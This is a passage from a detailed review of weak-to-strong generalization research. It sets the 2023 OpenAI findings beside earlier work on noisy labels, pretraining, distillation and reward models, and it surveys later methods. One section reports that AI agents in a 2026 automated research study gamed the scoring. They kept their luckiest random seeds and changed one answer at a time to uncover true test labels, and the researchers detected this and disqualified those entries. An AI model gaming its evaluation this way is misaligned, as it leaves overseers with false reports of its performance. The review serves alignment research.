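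Another precedent uses a teacher larger than the student, the reverse of the weak-to-strong setup. In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019) found that a small network can learn less from a very large teacher than from a medium-sized one. They therefore trained a medium-sized "teacher assistant" on the large network's predictions and used it to teach the small network. Adding a four-layer assistant between a ten-layer teacher and a two-layer student raised the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 72.6% to 73.5%. A similar arrangement on ImageNet raised accuracy from 66.6% to 67.4%. The best assistant was the one whose accuracy was about midway between the teacher's and the student's, which was not always the one midway in size.

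Mirzadeh and colleagues attributed the benefit partly to the student's limited capacity, since a small network can't imitate a very complex one. That explanation can't apply to the chess chain, where the student is the larger model. The students in Mirzadeh's experiments also saw the true labels during training.

Like the 2023 chain, *Deep Growing Learning* (2017) moved from smaller models to larger ones. It began with a shallow image classifier trained on a few true labels, then used deeper networks as the supply of reliable self-generated labels grew. This was meant to avoid overfitting while labels were scarce. The method selected which self-generated labels to use, whereas the 2023 chain did no such selection and used no true labels after the first supervisor.

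### Verdict: direct precedent for the loss, partial for its gain and for the chain

As a method, the confidence loss was a new combination of known parts. Reed and colleagues had published the central formula nine years earlier, and gradually increasing the weight was standard advice by 2013. The balanced threshold closely resembles the penalty that Arazo and colleagues used.

The size of the confidence loss's effect was much harder to foresee. Reed and colleagues' original loss gave large gains when labels were missing or swapped by a fixed rule, but almost none in the random-noise tests of 2019, and even the improved version gained only about two points on realistic errors. Burns and colleagues gave the student's own answers far more weight than Reed and colleagues had, which makes sense only if those answers are better than the labels. Pretraining is the most plausible reason that they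 were. Burns and colleagues did not publish a comparison that would settle this, such as the same loss with a weight of 0.2 or with a student that had no pretraining.

The precedents for the chain of progressively larger models are less close. Work on gradual self-training gives the best explanation of when several small steps should work better than one large step, but its models stayed the same size. The 2017 work did use growing networks, but it relied on true labels.

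## Large pretrained students and reward models

OpenAI explained its results by saying that the student already has the relevant ability and the weak labels only indicate which task to perform. Most older experiments on label noise trained students from random weights, so they could not have tested this idea. But from 2019 on, several groups studied how pretraining affects image networks that then learn from wrong labels, and some of their published figures allow a comparison with a strong ceiling.

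### Answers without finetuning

Burns and colleagues tested whether the largest models needed finetuning. On seven language tasks, they gave models an instruction, either alone or with five correctly answered examples, without changing the weights. Most models did poorly, but with five examples the largest did about as well on many of the tasks as they did after finetuning on true labels. Five examples can't teach a model much science or ethics, so these models must have learned nearly everything they needed in pretraining.

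The team then used the weak supervisor's answers as labels for the five examples. A supervisor that is right 60% of the time gets all five right only about 8% of the time. The models were less accurate with these labels than with correct ones, so the labels did more than identify the task. Even so, for the largest students, prompting with five weak labels worked at least as well as naive finetuning. Finetuning with the confidence loss generally worked best.

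Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, turned this into a method. They asked a small model, Falcon 7B, to answer questions in the style of a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in a film, it wrongly named John Wayne. They then put some of Falcon's other pirate answers in GPT-3.5's prompt and asked it the same question. GPT-3.5 kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman. The method finetunes the strong model on answers produced this way instead of on the weak model's answers.

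Somerstep and colleagues also proved that, in their model of the problem, naive finetuning can't remove a weak supervisor's systematic error, however much data there is. The student's behaviour ends up somewhere between its supervisor's and its own original behaviour. Rewriting the labels avoids this, but the proof assumes that the strong model can already produce the right behaviour. The proof shows how weak labels could draw out an ability, but not how often real models have it.

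### Better features from wrong labels

Another 2023 experiment looked inside the student. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal features while the model itself stays fixed. If a probe does well, the features represent the answer in a form that is easy to read off. Burns and colleagues compared three kinds of training, averaged over some of the language tasks:

| Training | Accuracy |
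| --- | --- |
| Probe on the original model, with true labels | 72% |
| Finetuning on weak labels, then a probe with true labels | 78% |
| Finetuning on true labels | 82% |

Finetuning on weak labels closed 60% of the gap between the original features and full finetuning on true labels. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the naively finetuned student's own answers. Such a student's features therefore contain better information about the truth than its answers do, and some of the harm from weak labels must occur in the last step, where the student turns features into answers.

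The probe needs true labels, so this is not a remedy for weak supervision. The experiment also does not show how much of the 6-point gain depended on the weak labels being informative. Repeating it with random labels would show whether training on the task's questions is enough to improve the features.

The 2023 team compared the result to a finding by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues that networks trained on misleading cues can give very biased answers and still represent the right concept well. Li, Zhang and colleagues had earlier used almost the same procedure on noisy labels in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (2020). They trained networks on faulty labels, then fitted a linear model to the networks' features with a small set of clean labels.

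In one experiment, a network had to find the largest number of connections at any node in a graph. The researchers added random noise with a mean of 10 to every training label. A network trained on such labels tends to answer about 10 too high, and this one's test error was large. But its features had a clear linear relationship with the true answer, so a linear model could correct the shift.

Their theorem explains when this works. If the true answer is a linear function of certain features, and the faulty labels depend on the same features in some other way, a network whose design suits the task can learn useful features from those labels. For example, whether a film review is positive may depend on how much praise and complaint it contains. A supervisor that overweights praise will mislabel some reviews, but the student can still learn from its labels to measure both.

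Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested label errors that depended on the individual example. On Clothing1M, the shopping images with real label errors, a linear model trained on a suitable network's features could outperform some sophisticated methods that used clean labels. This closely matches the 2023 experiment, except that they attributed the quality of the features to the network's architecture, whereas OpenAI's explanation relies on pretraining.

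### Pretraining as protection against label noise

The benefit of pretraining for learning from noisy labels was well documented by 2023. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) pretrained a network on a small-image version of ImageNet and finetuned it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They replaced between 0% and 100% of the labels with random ones, in steps of 10 points, and averaged the test error across these noise levels. Pretraining lowered this average from 28.7% to 15.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.4% to 39.1% on CIFAR-100.

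The pretrained networks trained for 10 epochs and the others for 100, so the pretrained ones had less time to memorise wrong labels. This is partly a benefit of pretraining, since a network that starts with good features needs less training. More importantly, this pretraining used human labels for a similar task, unlike the pretraining in the 2023 experiments.

Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise*, removed that difference. In contrastive learning, a network learns without labels to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture and different features to different pictures. Ghosh and Lan pretrained a network in this way on the same images it would later learn to classify, then finetuned it on noisy labels with ordinary cross-entropy. They also reported accuracy with clean labels, which makes it possible to calculate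 PGR:

| Dataset and label errors | Correct labels | Accuracy from scratch | Accuracy with pretraining | PGR from scratch | PGR with pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 90% randomised | 19% | 42.7% | 82.9% | 31% | 85% |
| CIFAR-100, 90% randomised | 10.9% | 10.1% | 52.1% | −1% | 64% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% swapped in half of the classes | 80% | 80.1% | 88.4% | 1% | 57% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% swapped in every class | 60% | 42.7% | 54.3% | −103% | −37% |

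A randomised label is sometimes correct by chance, so 19% of the labels in the first row are right. "Swapped" labels always change to one specific similar class, such as from truck to car. The networks trained from scratch had a different design from the pretrained ones, so pretraining may not account for the whole improvement.

In the last row, the student was less accurate than its labels even with pretraining, although most labels in every class were correct. The gain was also modest on Clothing1M, where contrastive pretraining gave 73.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for a network pretrained on ImageNet labels. *SCARF* (2021) studied another contrastive method in networks trained with softened labels. Pretraining raised their accuracy by a relative average of 1.5% when the labels were clean and 2.6% when 30% of them were randomised.

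Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, offered a mathematical explanation. If pretraining gives nearly identical features to all pictures in a group, such as apples, a linear classifier can hardly treat one apple differently from the others, so it has to follow the group's majority label. In the simplest case, with groups of equal size and evenly spread errors, the classifier recovers every true label up to the same label error rate as in the theorem by Priebe and colleagues.

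In a full network, pretraining hardly improved how well the strongest responses matched the true labels, but it greatly weakened the small responses that a network uses to memorise exceptions. Pretraining therefore seems to have helped mainly by making random errors harder to fit. OpenAI's explanation depends more on the truth being easy to learn. The difference matters when a weak supervisor is wrong about a whole group of examples, because a student whose features treat the group as one will learn the error.

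Tänzer and colleagues found that BERT resists random label errors for several epochs and attributed this mostly to pretraining. But in *NoiseBench* (2024), which used the same task of finding names in text, models began memorising real label errors immediately and simulated ones only later. The real errors included mistakes by crowd workers, automatic labelling and language models. The last two kinds closely resemble a weak supervisor's errors, so the earlier results probably overstate how much pretraining protects a weak-to-strong student.

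### The trend with student size

For a given supervisor, PGR rose with student size on the language tasks and fell with student size in chess. PGR can fall even if larger students are just as accurate as smaller ones, when their extra ability raises their ceiling but not their accuracy. For example, if a supervisor solves 20% of puzzles and every student solves 24%, PGR is 40% for a student with a ceiling of 30% and only 10% for one with a ceiling of 60%.

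Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, had measured something similar for students with too few labels. They pretrained networks of many sizes on ImageNet pictures without labels, then finetuned them on either 1% or 100% of the true labels:

| Network | Accuracy with 1% of labels | Accuracy with 100% of labels | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
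| Smallest (24 million weights) | 57.9% | 76.3% | 18.4 points |
| Largest (795 million weights) | 74.9% | 83.1% | 8.2 points |

The larger network came much closer to its ceiling. These labels were all correct, but learning from correct labels is related to learning from labels with random errors, because Guan and colleagues calculated that many very noisy labels are as useful as a few clean ones. No such conversion exists for systematic errors.

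Chen and colleagues also tried self-training. They finetuned their largest network on 1% of the labels, then used it to label images for a student of the same design. The student reached 76.6% accuracy. That is a PGR of about 21%, although this student was no larger than its teacher.

The best earlier evidence on PGR and size comes from two numbers that Xue and colleagues published for another purpose. They finetuned two pretrained networks on CIFAR-100 with 80% of the labels wrong at random, using a technique that blends pairs of images. The smaller network reached 30.3% accuracy, and one with 46 times as many weights reached 69.4%. They did not report either network's accuracy with clean labels, but their other results are enough to set limits:

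- The smaller network reached 64.4% with only 20% of the labels wrong. Its ceiling should be at least that high, which puts its PGR at 23% or less.
- The larger network's ceiling can't exceed 100%, so its PGR was at least 62%.

PGR therefore rose with student size in this experiment, regardless of the exact ceilings. But the experiment compared only two networks, which also differed in design, and the label errors were random. Burns and colleagues measured PGR across a range of student sizes, using labels from real weak models and a ceiling for every student.

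None of these studies would have predicted the fall in chess. Mirzadeh and colleagues had shown in 2019 that a wide gap between teacher and student can hurt, but their teacher was the larger model. Another experiment by Burns and colleagues offers a better clue. They finetuned models on correct solutions to puzzles that people find easy. The models improved on puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did no better than the same models without finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse. A weak chess supervisor presumably gets mostly easy puzzles right, so even its correct labels may fail to draw out the student's skill at hard puzzles.

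### Why reward models recovered so little

On reward modelling, naive finetuning usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor.

The "true" labels are only raters' opinions, but random rater errors in the test data don't explain the low PGR, because they leave it unchanged. If a share q of the test labels is wrong at random, every difference in accuracy between two models shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2q, which cancels out in PGR. Suppose the real accuracies of the supervisor, student and ceiling are 70%, 73% and 90%. With q = 25%, the measured accuracies are 60%, 61.5% and 70%, and PGR is 15% in both cases. Random errors in the training data can lower the ceiling and narrow the gap, but they don't explain why the student recovers so little of the remaining gap.

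Earlier work on search would have suggested a better result. In 2017, Dehghani and colleagues trained networks to predict which of two documents a search formula ranked higher, and their best networks clearly outperformed the formula. A reward model has much the same structure. It scores each reply, and the difference between the two scores determines the predicted preference. Learning from a weak supervisor's preferences is therefore not hopeless in itself. But the search networks had millions of queries to learn from, and nobody knows what share of the possible gain they achieved.

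Burns and colleagues at OpenAI suspected that the base models didn't represent the quality of a reply clearly enough. So they first trained the student to predict the text of all the replies in the comparison data, including the worst ones, ignoring the raters' preferences. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. They gave the strong ceiling the same extra training, so a better student alone doesn't explain the gain. PGR also rose when the supervisor received the extra training as well. When they also stopped training at the best point according to the true labels, PGR reached about 30 to 40%, similar to the other tasks.

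Some replies came from people or from stronger models, so the student may have learned from them what good replies look like. The team acknowledged this and suggested collecting replies only from weaker models.

Unsupervised training on a task's own data was already an established idea. Burns and colleagues cited a 2015 paper by Andrew Dai and Quoc Le, and a 2017 study in which a model trained to predict the text of online reviews came to represent their sentiment clearly. Ghosh and Lan had also combined the idea with faulty labels by pretraining their network on the same images, without labels, before training it on the noisy labels. Their network had no earlier pretraining, which may be one reason its gains were so much larger.

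Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) returned to reward modelling in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small public models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. They used three sets of 4,000 comparisons between more and less harmless replies: one for finetuning on true labels, one for weak supervision and one for testing. A given student did better with a more capable supervisor, as in the 2023 experiments.

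They also proved a limit on the student's gain:

supervisor's error − student's error ≤ C × √D

D is the disagreement between the two models' predicted probabilities, and C is a constant. Charikar and colleagues had shown that, under certain conditions, disagreement guarantees a minimum gain. This result adds a maximum gain, which naive finetuning lowers by training the student to reduce D. The result is consistent with the reward models copying many of their supervisors' mistakes, but it doesn't explain why they copied more than the students trained on language tasks did.

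### Had the students already seen the answers?

The results with five examples also support an objection to the whole experiment. If a short prompt can bring out most of a model's ability, the model may have seen very similar questions, with good answers, in its pretraining text. The weak labels would then only bring out what it had already learned from people. A superhuman model would have no such text to learn superhuman answers from. Burns and colleagues raised this problem themselves and called it pretraining leakage. They thought the pretraining text very likely included simple science questions like those in SciQ.

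The team answered with the vision experiment, in which the larger student recovered about 41% of the gap although its pretraining had included no labels. This shows that a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen labelled answers in pretraining, but not how much leakage raised the results on language tasks. The team suspected that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, but left this for later work.

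Hendrycks and colleagues ran a more direct check in 2019. They removed 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data and repeated the experiment with random label errors. The average test error was 14.5%, compared with 15.9% with those classes included, so the network's robustness did not depend on having seen the same kinds of object. The equivalent for a language model would be to remove all text that resembles the test questions and pretrain it again, which is far more expensive.

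The chess results suggest that exposure during pretraining isn't enough either. The pretraining data contained games by players rated 1800 or higher, well above beginner level, yet students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. Those games showed the moves people played, which were not always the best ones.

Later theory has not settled the matter because it starts from different assumptions. Somerstep and colleagues assume that the strong model can already produce the right answers, so what critics call leakage could be one source of the knowledge the method needs. The 2026 analysis of random-feature networks doesn't require pretraining, but its student can't recover anything its teacher couldn't represent. A superhuman student would have to recover things its teacher couldn't represent, without human examples of the right answer.

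### Verdict: partial precedent for pretraining and for the trend with size

By 2022, researchers had good evidence that pretraining helps a student resist wrong labels, and work by Li, Zhang and colleagues had closely anticipated the linear-probe result. The precedent for pretraining is partial, mainly because the large gains came when the errors were random. When the errors were more systematic, pretraining helped less, and the student sometimes still did worse than its labels. The high PGR on language tasks was therefore better than these earlier results suggested.

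Xue and colleagues didn't calculate the rise in PGR with student size, but it is implicit in their figures. None of these studies foreshadowed the opposite trend in chess. For reward models, the general theory of random label noise and the experiments on search both suggested a larger gain. Studies of noisy human preferences would be the natural place to look for a warning, since they deal with mistakes that raters make and a reward model can learn.

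## Noisy-label methods tried on the weak-to-strong problem

If weak-to-strong learning is a case of learning from noisy labels, methods designed for noisy labels should make the students more accurate. The confidence loss improved accuracy on the 2023 language tasks, but most of the other methods that Burns and colleagues tried brought no reliable gain. By 2026, some newer methods were recovering nearly all of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on true labels. Their developers all had access to true labels in some form, which makes the results harder to interpret.

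### Early attempts at OpenAI

The most direct test used generalized cross-entropy, a loss that Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu designed in 2018 to resist label noise. If the student gives the training label a probability p, the loss is

(1 − p^q) / q

where q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. A larger q weakens the influence of labels that the student finds implausible. Under cross-entropy, a label with p = 10% pushes on the student's raw score nine times as hard as one with p = 90%. With q = 0.7, it pushes only about twice as hard.

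Burns and colleagues found that the loss did not improve on cross-entropy. A likely reason is that it can discount a wrong label only if the student gives that label a low probability, and their students repeated most of the supervisor's mistakes.

They also tried training only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% accurate. The supervisor's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, so the filter wasn't picking the wrong examples. But soft labels already give the student that confidence information, and the filter discards at least 80% of the data.

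Adding random errors to the weak labels made students imitate the supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but did not make them more accurate. Random errors obscure the supervisor's correct answers as well as its mistakes, so reducing imitation does not help by itself.

The OpenAI team also tried training the student model to give similar answers to similar inputs, a condition of the theorem by Wei and colleagues. They had the student rephrase each question and penalised it for answering the two versions differently. This made no difference on a selection of language datasets. Stronger weight penalties, averaging the model's weights over training, and limiting how much finetuning could change the model didn't help either.

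These experiments were preliminary, and the team warned that some of the methods might have worked with better tuning. The results are weak evidence against any single method, but so many failures suggest that the standard remedies don't transfer easily.

### Tests with open models

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments in 2024 with two public models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The confidence loss did better than cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 informative datasets. If the two losses were equally good, the confidence loss would win on at least 16 only about 1.3% of the time. Tests that also use the size of the differences gave weaker evidence, with p = .135 for a t-test and p = .079 for a Wilcoxon test. The confidence loss seems to have helped on most datasets, but by small amounts compared with some of the differences between datasets.

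This is consistent with the much larger gain that Burns and colleagues reported for their largest students. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on the 2023 charts and found that the confidence loss had little effect there too.

The group also tried several ways of correcting the labels:

- **Repeated self-training.** The trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model learned from the new labels. Even a perfect imitator should then match the first student instead of the supervisor. Two rounds brought no consistent gain.
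- **Relabelling with probes.** The researchers fitted simple classifiers to Llama's internal features, using the weak labels, and trained the student on the classifiers' predictions. This did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training.
- **Filtering.** They dropped the 10% of examples on which a probe disagreed most strongly with the weak label. They also tried TopoFilter, a noisy-label method that keeps examples connected to a large group with the same label in the model's feature space. Neither filter helped consistently.

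EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training might already be close to bringing out everything the student knew about these tasks.

Noise-tolerant losses did better in a later comparison. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) used Qwen-14B as the student and two smaller models as supervisors. The losses tested included reverse KL, which swaps the roles of student and supervisor in a standard measure of how much their probabilities differ. The table gives the PGR for each loss.

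| Supervisor | Dataset | Cross-entropy | Confidence loss | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46% | 61% | 48% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 4% | −11% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21% | 27% | 31% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 45% | 59% | 50% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21% | 21% | 31% |

Reverse KL beat cross-entropy all six times, although twice by only about two points. The confidence loss brought larger gains on SciQ, but with GPT-2 as supervisor it made the student worse than its supervisor on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. GPT-2 was only 65% accurate there, and the naively finetuned student was 66% accurate. The confidence loss reinforces the student's own answers, which helps little when they are this inaccurate.

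### Two researchers and nine AI agents

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a study in which AI agents searched for better weak-to-strong methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. In 2023, naive finetuning had recovered only about 10% of the gap on a similar task, reward modelling.

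Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, bringing out the student's knowledge without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The best method reached a PGR of 23%.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had a different, vaguely worded starting direction, and they shared findings and code. Their best method reached a PGR of 97%. The search took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

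The agents couldn't see the true labels, but they had an important advantage in being able to submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The test set therefore also guided how they developed their methods. Some agents exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the luckiest, or by changing one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which reveals the true label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the announcement of the study, states that the researchers detected cheating and disqualified the entries involved. Even without cheating, developing methods against a visible test score tends to favour those that suit that particular test.

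The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' best methods on new tasks, where they could change the settings but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 94% on checking mathematical answers and 47% on checking code. The other reached 75% on mathematics but made performance worse on code, where the student's answers without finetuning were much weaker. The successes on new data can't be due to lucky seeds, so at least some of the improvement was real.

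### Posterior labels and a method from 1979

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 78%, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects it accordingly. It has these steps:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies. Its average preference gives a prior, a first estimate of the right answer that doesn't depend on the weak labels.
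2. Describe each example by four numbers: the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
3. Estimate two rates for each example from these numbers. One is the chance that the supervisor picks reply A when A is better, and the other is the chance that it picks A when B is better. The method chooses the formulas for these rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.
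4. Combine the prior with the weak label by Bayes' rule. The result is the posterior, a corrected soft label.
5. Make the posteriors more extreme where they are confident and less extreme where they are uncertain, then train the student on them.
6. Re-estimate the supervisor's error rates with the help of the trained student's predictions, recompute the labels and train again. The method does this twice.

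Suppose the prior gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor picks A 80% of the time when A is better and 30% of the time when B is better, the posterior for A is

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 40%

so the corrected label leans towards B. On an example where the supervisor is barely better than guessing, with rates of 55% and 45%, the posterior for A is 66%, and the strong model's opinion prevails.

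The precursor of this method comes from medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records in which several observers answer the same question and nobody knows the true answer. Their method starts with an estimate of each patient's true answer, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each observer's error rates. It then re-estimates the true answers, giving more weight to the reliable observers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The agents' last step uses the same procedure, called the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm.

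A weak-to-strong student has only one supervisor, so it can't use a method that needs several observers. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) points out that with one label per example, the majority vote is that label, so an algorithm that judges workers against the majority vote will rate them all as perfect. The paper instead trains a model on the noisy labels and uses the model's predictions as the estimate of the truth, since workers who answer at random will disagree with the model more often than careful ones.

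The agents' method also uses a model in place of the missing second observer. But a model trained on a single supervisor's labels may learn the supervisor's systematic mistakes and then confirm them. The agents avoided this in the first round by using the strong model before training it on any weak labels. That works only if the model learned something about the task in pretraining, which was rarely true of the models in older work.

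Earlier work had also modelled error rates that vary between examples. With two classes, the agents' two rates fill in the table of error rates that defines instance-dependent noise. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) describes the difficulty of estimating such a table, which for K classes contains K² functions of the whole input. An image input can be tens of thousands of numbers or more. As its title indicates, the paper uses confidence scores to make the estimation manageable. The agents likewise reduced each input to four numbers, including the supervisor's confidence. *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (2019) had already used EM to estimate how reliable each annotator is on each example.

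The posterior-label method therefore combines established parts, and its main addition is the untrained student's predictions. It also failed its most realistic test, in which Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system and data about which replies people find helpful. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues traced the failure to the first step, because the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. Weak preferences put the prior close to 50%. In the first case above, lowering the prior from 70% to 50% lowers the posterior for A from 40% to 22%. If the prior is always 50% and the supervisor is better than chance, the method can soften a weak label but never overturn it.

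The researchers had asked the model only for a single-letter answer, A or B, and thought that letting it reason first might give a stronger prior. But relabelling may also have limits. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) analysed a strong model that sees weak labels, infers which "concept" they illustrate, and writes new labels based on that concept. If it infers the wrong concept 10% of the time, about 10% of the new labels will follow the wrong concept, and more data won't remove them. Somerstep and colleagues proved that, in their mathematical model, training directly on weak labels also leaves an error, whereas an idealised procedure that corrects for the confusion does not. This is the same as the older problem of class-conditional noise, but with concepts in place of classes.

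### Neighbours as a check on labels

Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 75%, selects examples instead of correcting them. It represents each example by the strong model's internal features and scores it on four criteria: whether a simple classifier can predict its weak label from the features of other examples, how many of its nearest neighbours share its weak label, how close those neighbours are, and whether the supervisor is moderately confident. The student then trains on the top-scoring half.

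The use of neighbours in this method, which Wen and colleagues singled out as "alien", has a close precedent in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag, 2022). Lang and colleagues used a pretrained model such as BERT to find each example's 20 nearest neighbours. They calculated how many of these had a different weak label, counting closer ones more heavily, and compared the total with what random labels would produce. They called this measure the cut statistic and credited it to earlier work by Muhlenbach and colleagues on finding mislabelled examples. Only examples with unusually few disagreements stayed in the training set.

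On standard tests of rule-based labelling, their selection method raised the student's accuracy by up to 19 percentage points. The method used a validation set with true labels to choose how much data to keep, so it did not rely on the weak labels alone.

EleutherAI had tried nearly the same idea without success. Its filter removed only a tenth of the data, while the agents' method removed half, and the tasks and models were different. The agents also got frequent feedback from the test score as they searched for the right combination. The published results don't show which of these differences explains the different outcomes.

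Neighbour agreement can't reveal a mistake that the supervisor makes on a whole group of similar examples, because the neighbours share the wrong label and the filter rates that label as especially reliable.

### Learning when to trust the supervisor

Two other groups trained a model to judge which labels to use. Lang, Huang and Li used a separate dataset with true labels to train the student to predict whether it could answer a question correctly. During weak-to-strong training, the student used its own answer where it predicted that its answer was correct, and otherwise used the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. This method gave the highest PGR in all six of their comparisons, with values from 15% to 71%.

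In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal features whether the supervisor's answer is correct. For general-knowledge questions, they trained it on the labelled dataset MMLU, applied it to five other datasets, and kept the weak labels it rated most likely to be correct. The table shows the average accuracy of the largest student from each of two model families.

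| Student's training labels | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Weak labels, random selection | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Weak labels, most confident | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| Weak labels on which two supervisors agreed | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Weak labels chosen by the trust network | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

PGR would be misleading here because the supervisors were only 43.1% and 52.6% accurate, so both students would score about 80% on it without any finetuning. A better measure is the share of the improvement from true labels that each method achieved. For OLMo2-13B, random weak labels achieved 12% of it and trusted ones 96%. For Qwen3-14B, random labels achieved 87%, so a filter could add little.

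In chess, Qwen3-14B solved 44.1% of puzzles after training on trusted labels, 39.9% after training on true labels and 38.1% after training on randomly selected weak labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran two further experiments to find out why trusted labels worked best. When they replaced the few wrong moves in the trusted set with the official solutions, the student did slightly worse, at 43.6%. When they chose puzzles of the same difficulty without the trust network, it solved 35.9%. So neither cleaner labels nor easier puzzles explain the advantage of trusted labels over true ones. Some of the moves counted as wrong were actually strong, but most of the gain came from which puzzles the network selected.

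Selecting trusted labels also made a chain of intermediate models more useful. With trusted labels at each step, the final student solved 48.2% of puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model. With unfiltered labels, the chain added only one percentage point.

These gains depend on true labels from a related task, and in chess from the same task. About 95% of the trusted chess labels were correct, although the supervisor solved 6.9% of the test puzzles, so the trust network had removed nearly all the noise before the student started learning. The method is therefore useful where people can check some answers but not others. The results are weaker evidence on whether a student can learn from labels when nobody can tell which ones are wrong.

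### Agreement between supervisors

Dawid and Skene's original approach becomes possible again when there are several supervisors. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge individual steps of written reasoning about how switching off a gene affects a cell. They sorted the weak labels by whether the supervisors agreed on the step and whether the supervisors tended to agree on similar steps.

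Training on 100,000 selected examples gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 64.5% on an unfamiliar cell type, compared with 64.0% for training on all 351,000. Selection therefore greatly reduced the amount of training data but hardly improved the result. The supervision was also not weak in the 2023 sense, because one of the labelling models was eight times as large as the student and was given the true final answer.

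Relying on agreement can also mean choosing the wrong supervisors. Li and Cai (2026) proved this for linear students and squared error in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. They built on Charikar and colleagues' result that a student discards errors it can't express. Suppose one supervisor has an error of 10, of which the student can copy only 1, and another has an error of 4, all of which the student can copy. The first supervisor is the better teacher even though it is less accurate.

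Li and Cai also constructed two situations in which the supervisors give exactly the same answers but the truth differs. The best mixture gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 in one situation and 3/8 in the other, and no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two. Methods such as Dawid and Skene's avoid this problem by assuming that observers make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful for language models trained on similar text. A limited number of true labels can resolve the ambiguity, because choosing the weights for m supervisors requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student is.

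### Verdict: closest to research on unreliable raters

The failures at OpenAI and EleutherAI don't show that weak-to-strong learning is a different problem from learning with noisy labels. Many of the methods that failed rely on wrong labels seeming implausible to the student or clashing with the labels of similar examples. Random errors do this, but a weak supervisor's errors often don't. Islam and colleagues found that popular noisy-label methods can also fail on instance-dependent noise outside the weak-to-strong set-up.

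The methods that worked best added a second source of information about the labels, either the student's pretraining or a network that had learned from true labels on other examples. Dawid and Skene got this from additional observers in 1979. Their work is a partial precedent for the agents' posterior-label method, and the cut statistic is a direct precedent for using neighbours to select labels. The older methods could not provide a student whose predictions were useful before training began, and the production test failed because it lacked such a student.

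## How the earlier work was cited

Burns and colleagues tested a loss designed for noisy labels and cited the researchers who designed it, so they knew the noisy-label literature at least as a source of methods. That literature also contains results about what networks do with wrong labels, and several of these resemble the 2023 findings. The team's reference list shows which of these results they credited.

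### What the 2023 paper cites

The December 2023 version lists 135 works. By a hand count, 29 of them are about learning from wrong or missing labels, or from another model's predictions:

| Line of work | Works cited |
| --- | --- |
| Label noise | 10 |
| Semi-supervised learning and self-training | 9 |
| Distillation | 5 |
| Weak supervision | 3 |
| Domain adaptation (adjusting a model to unfamiliar data) | 2 |

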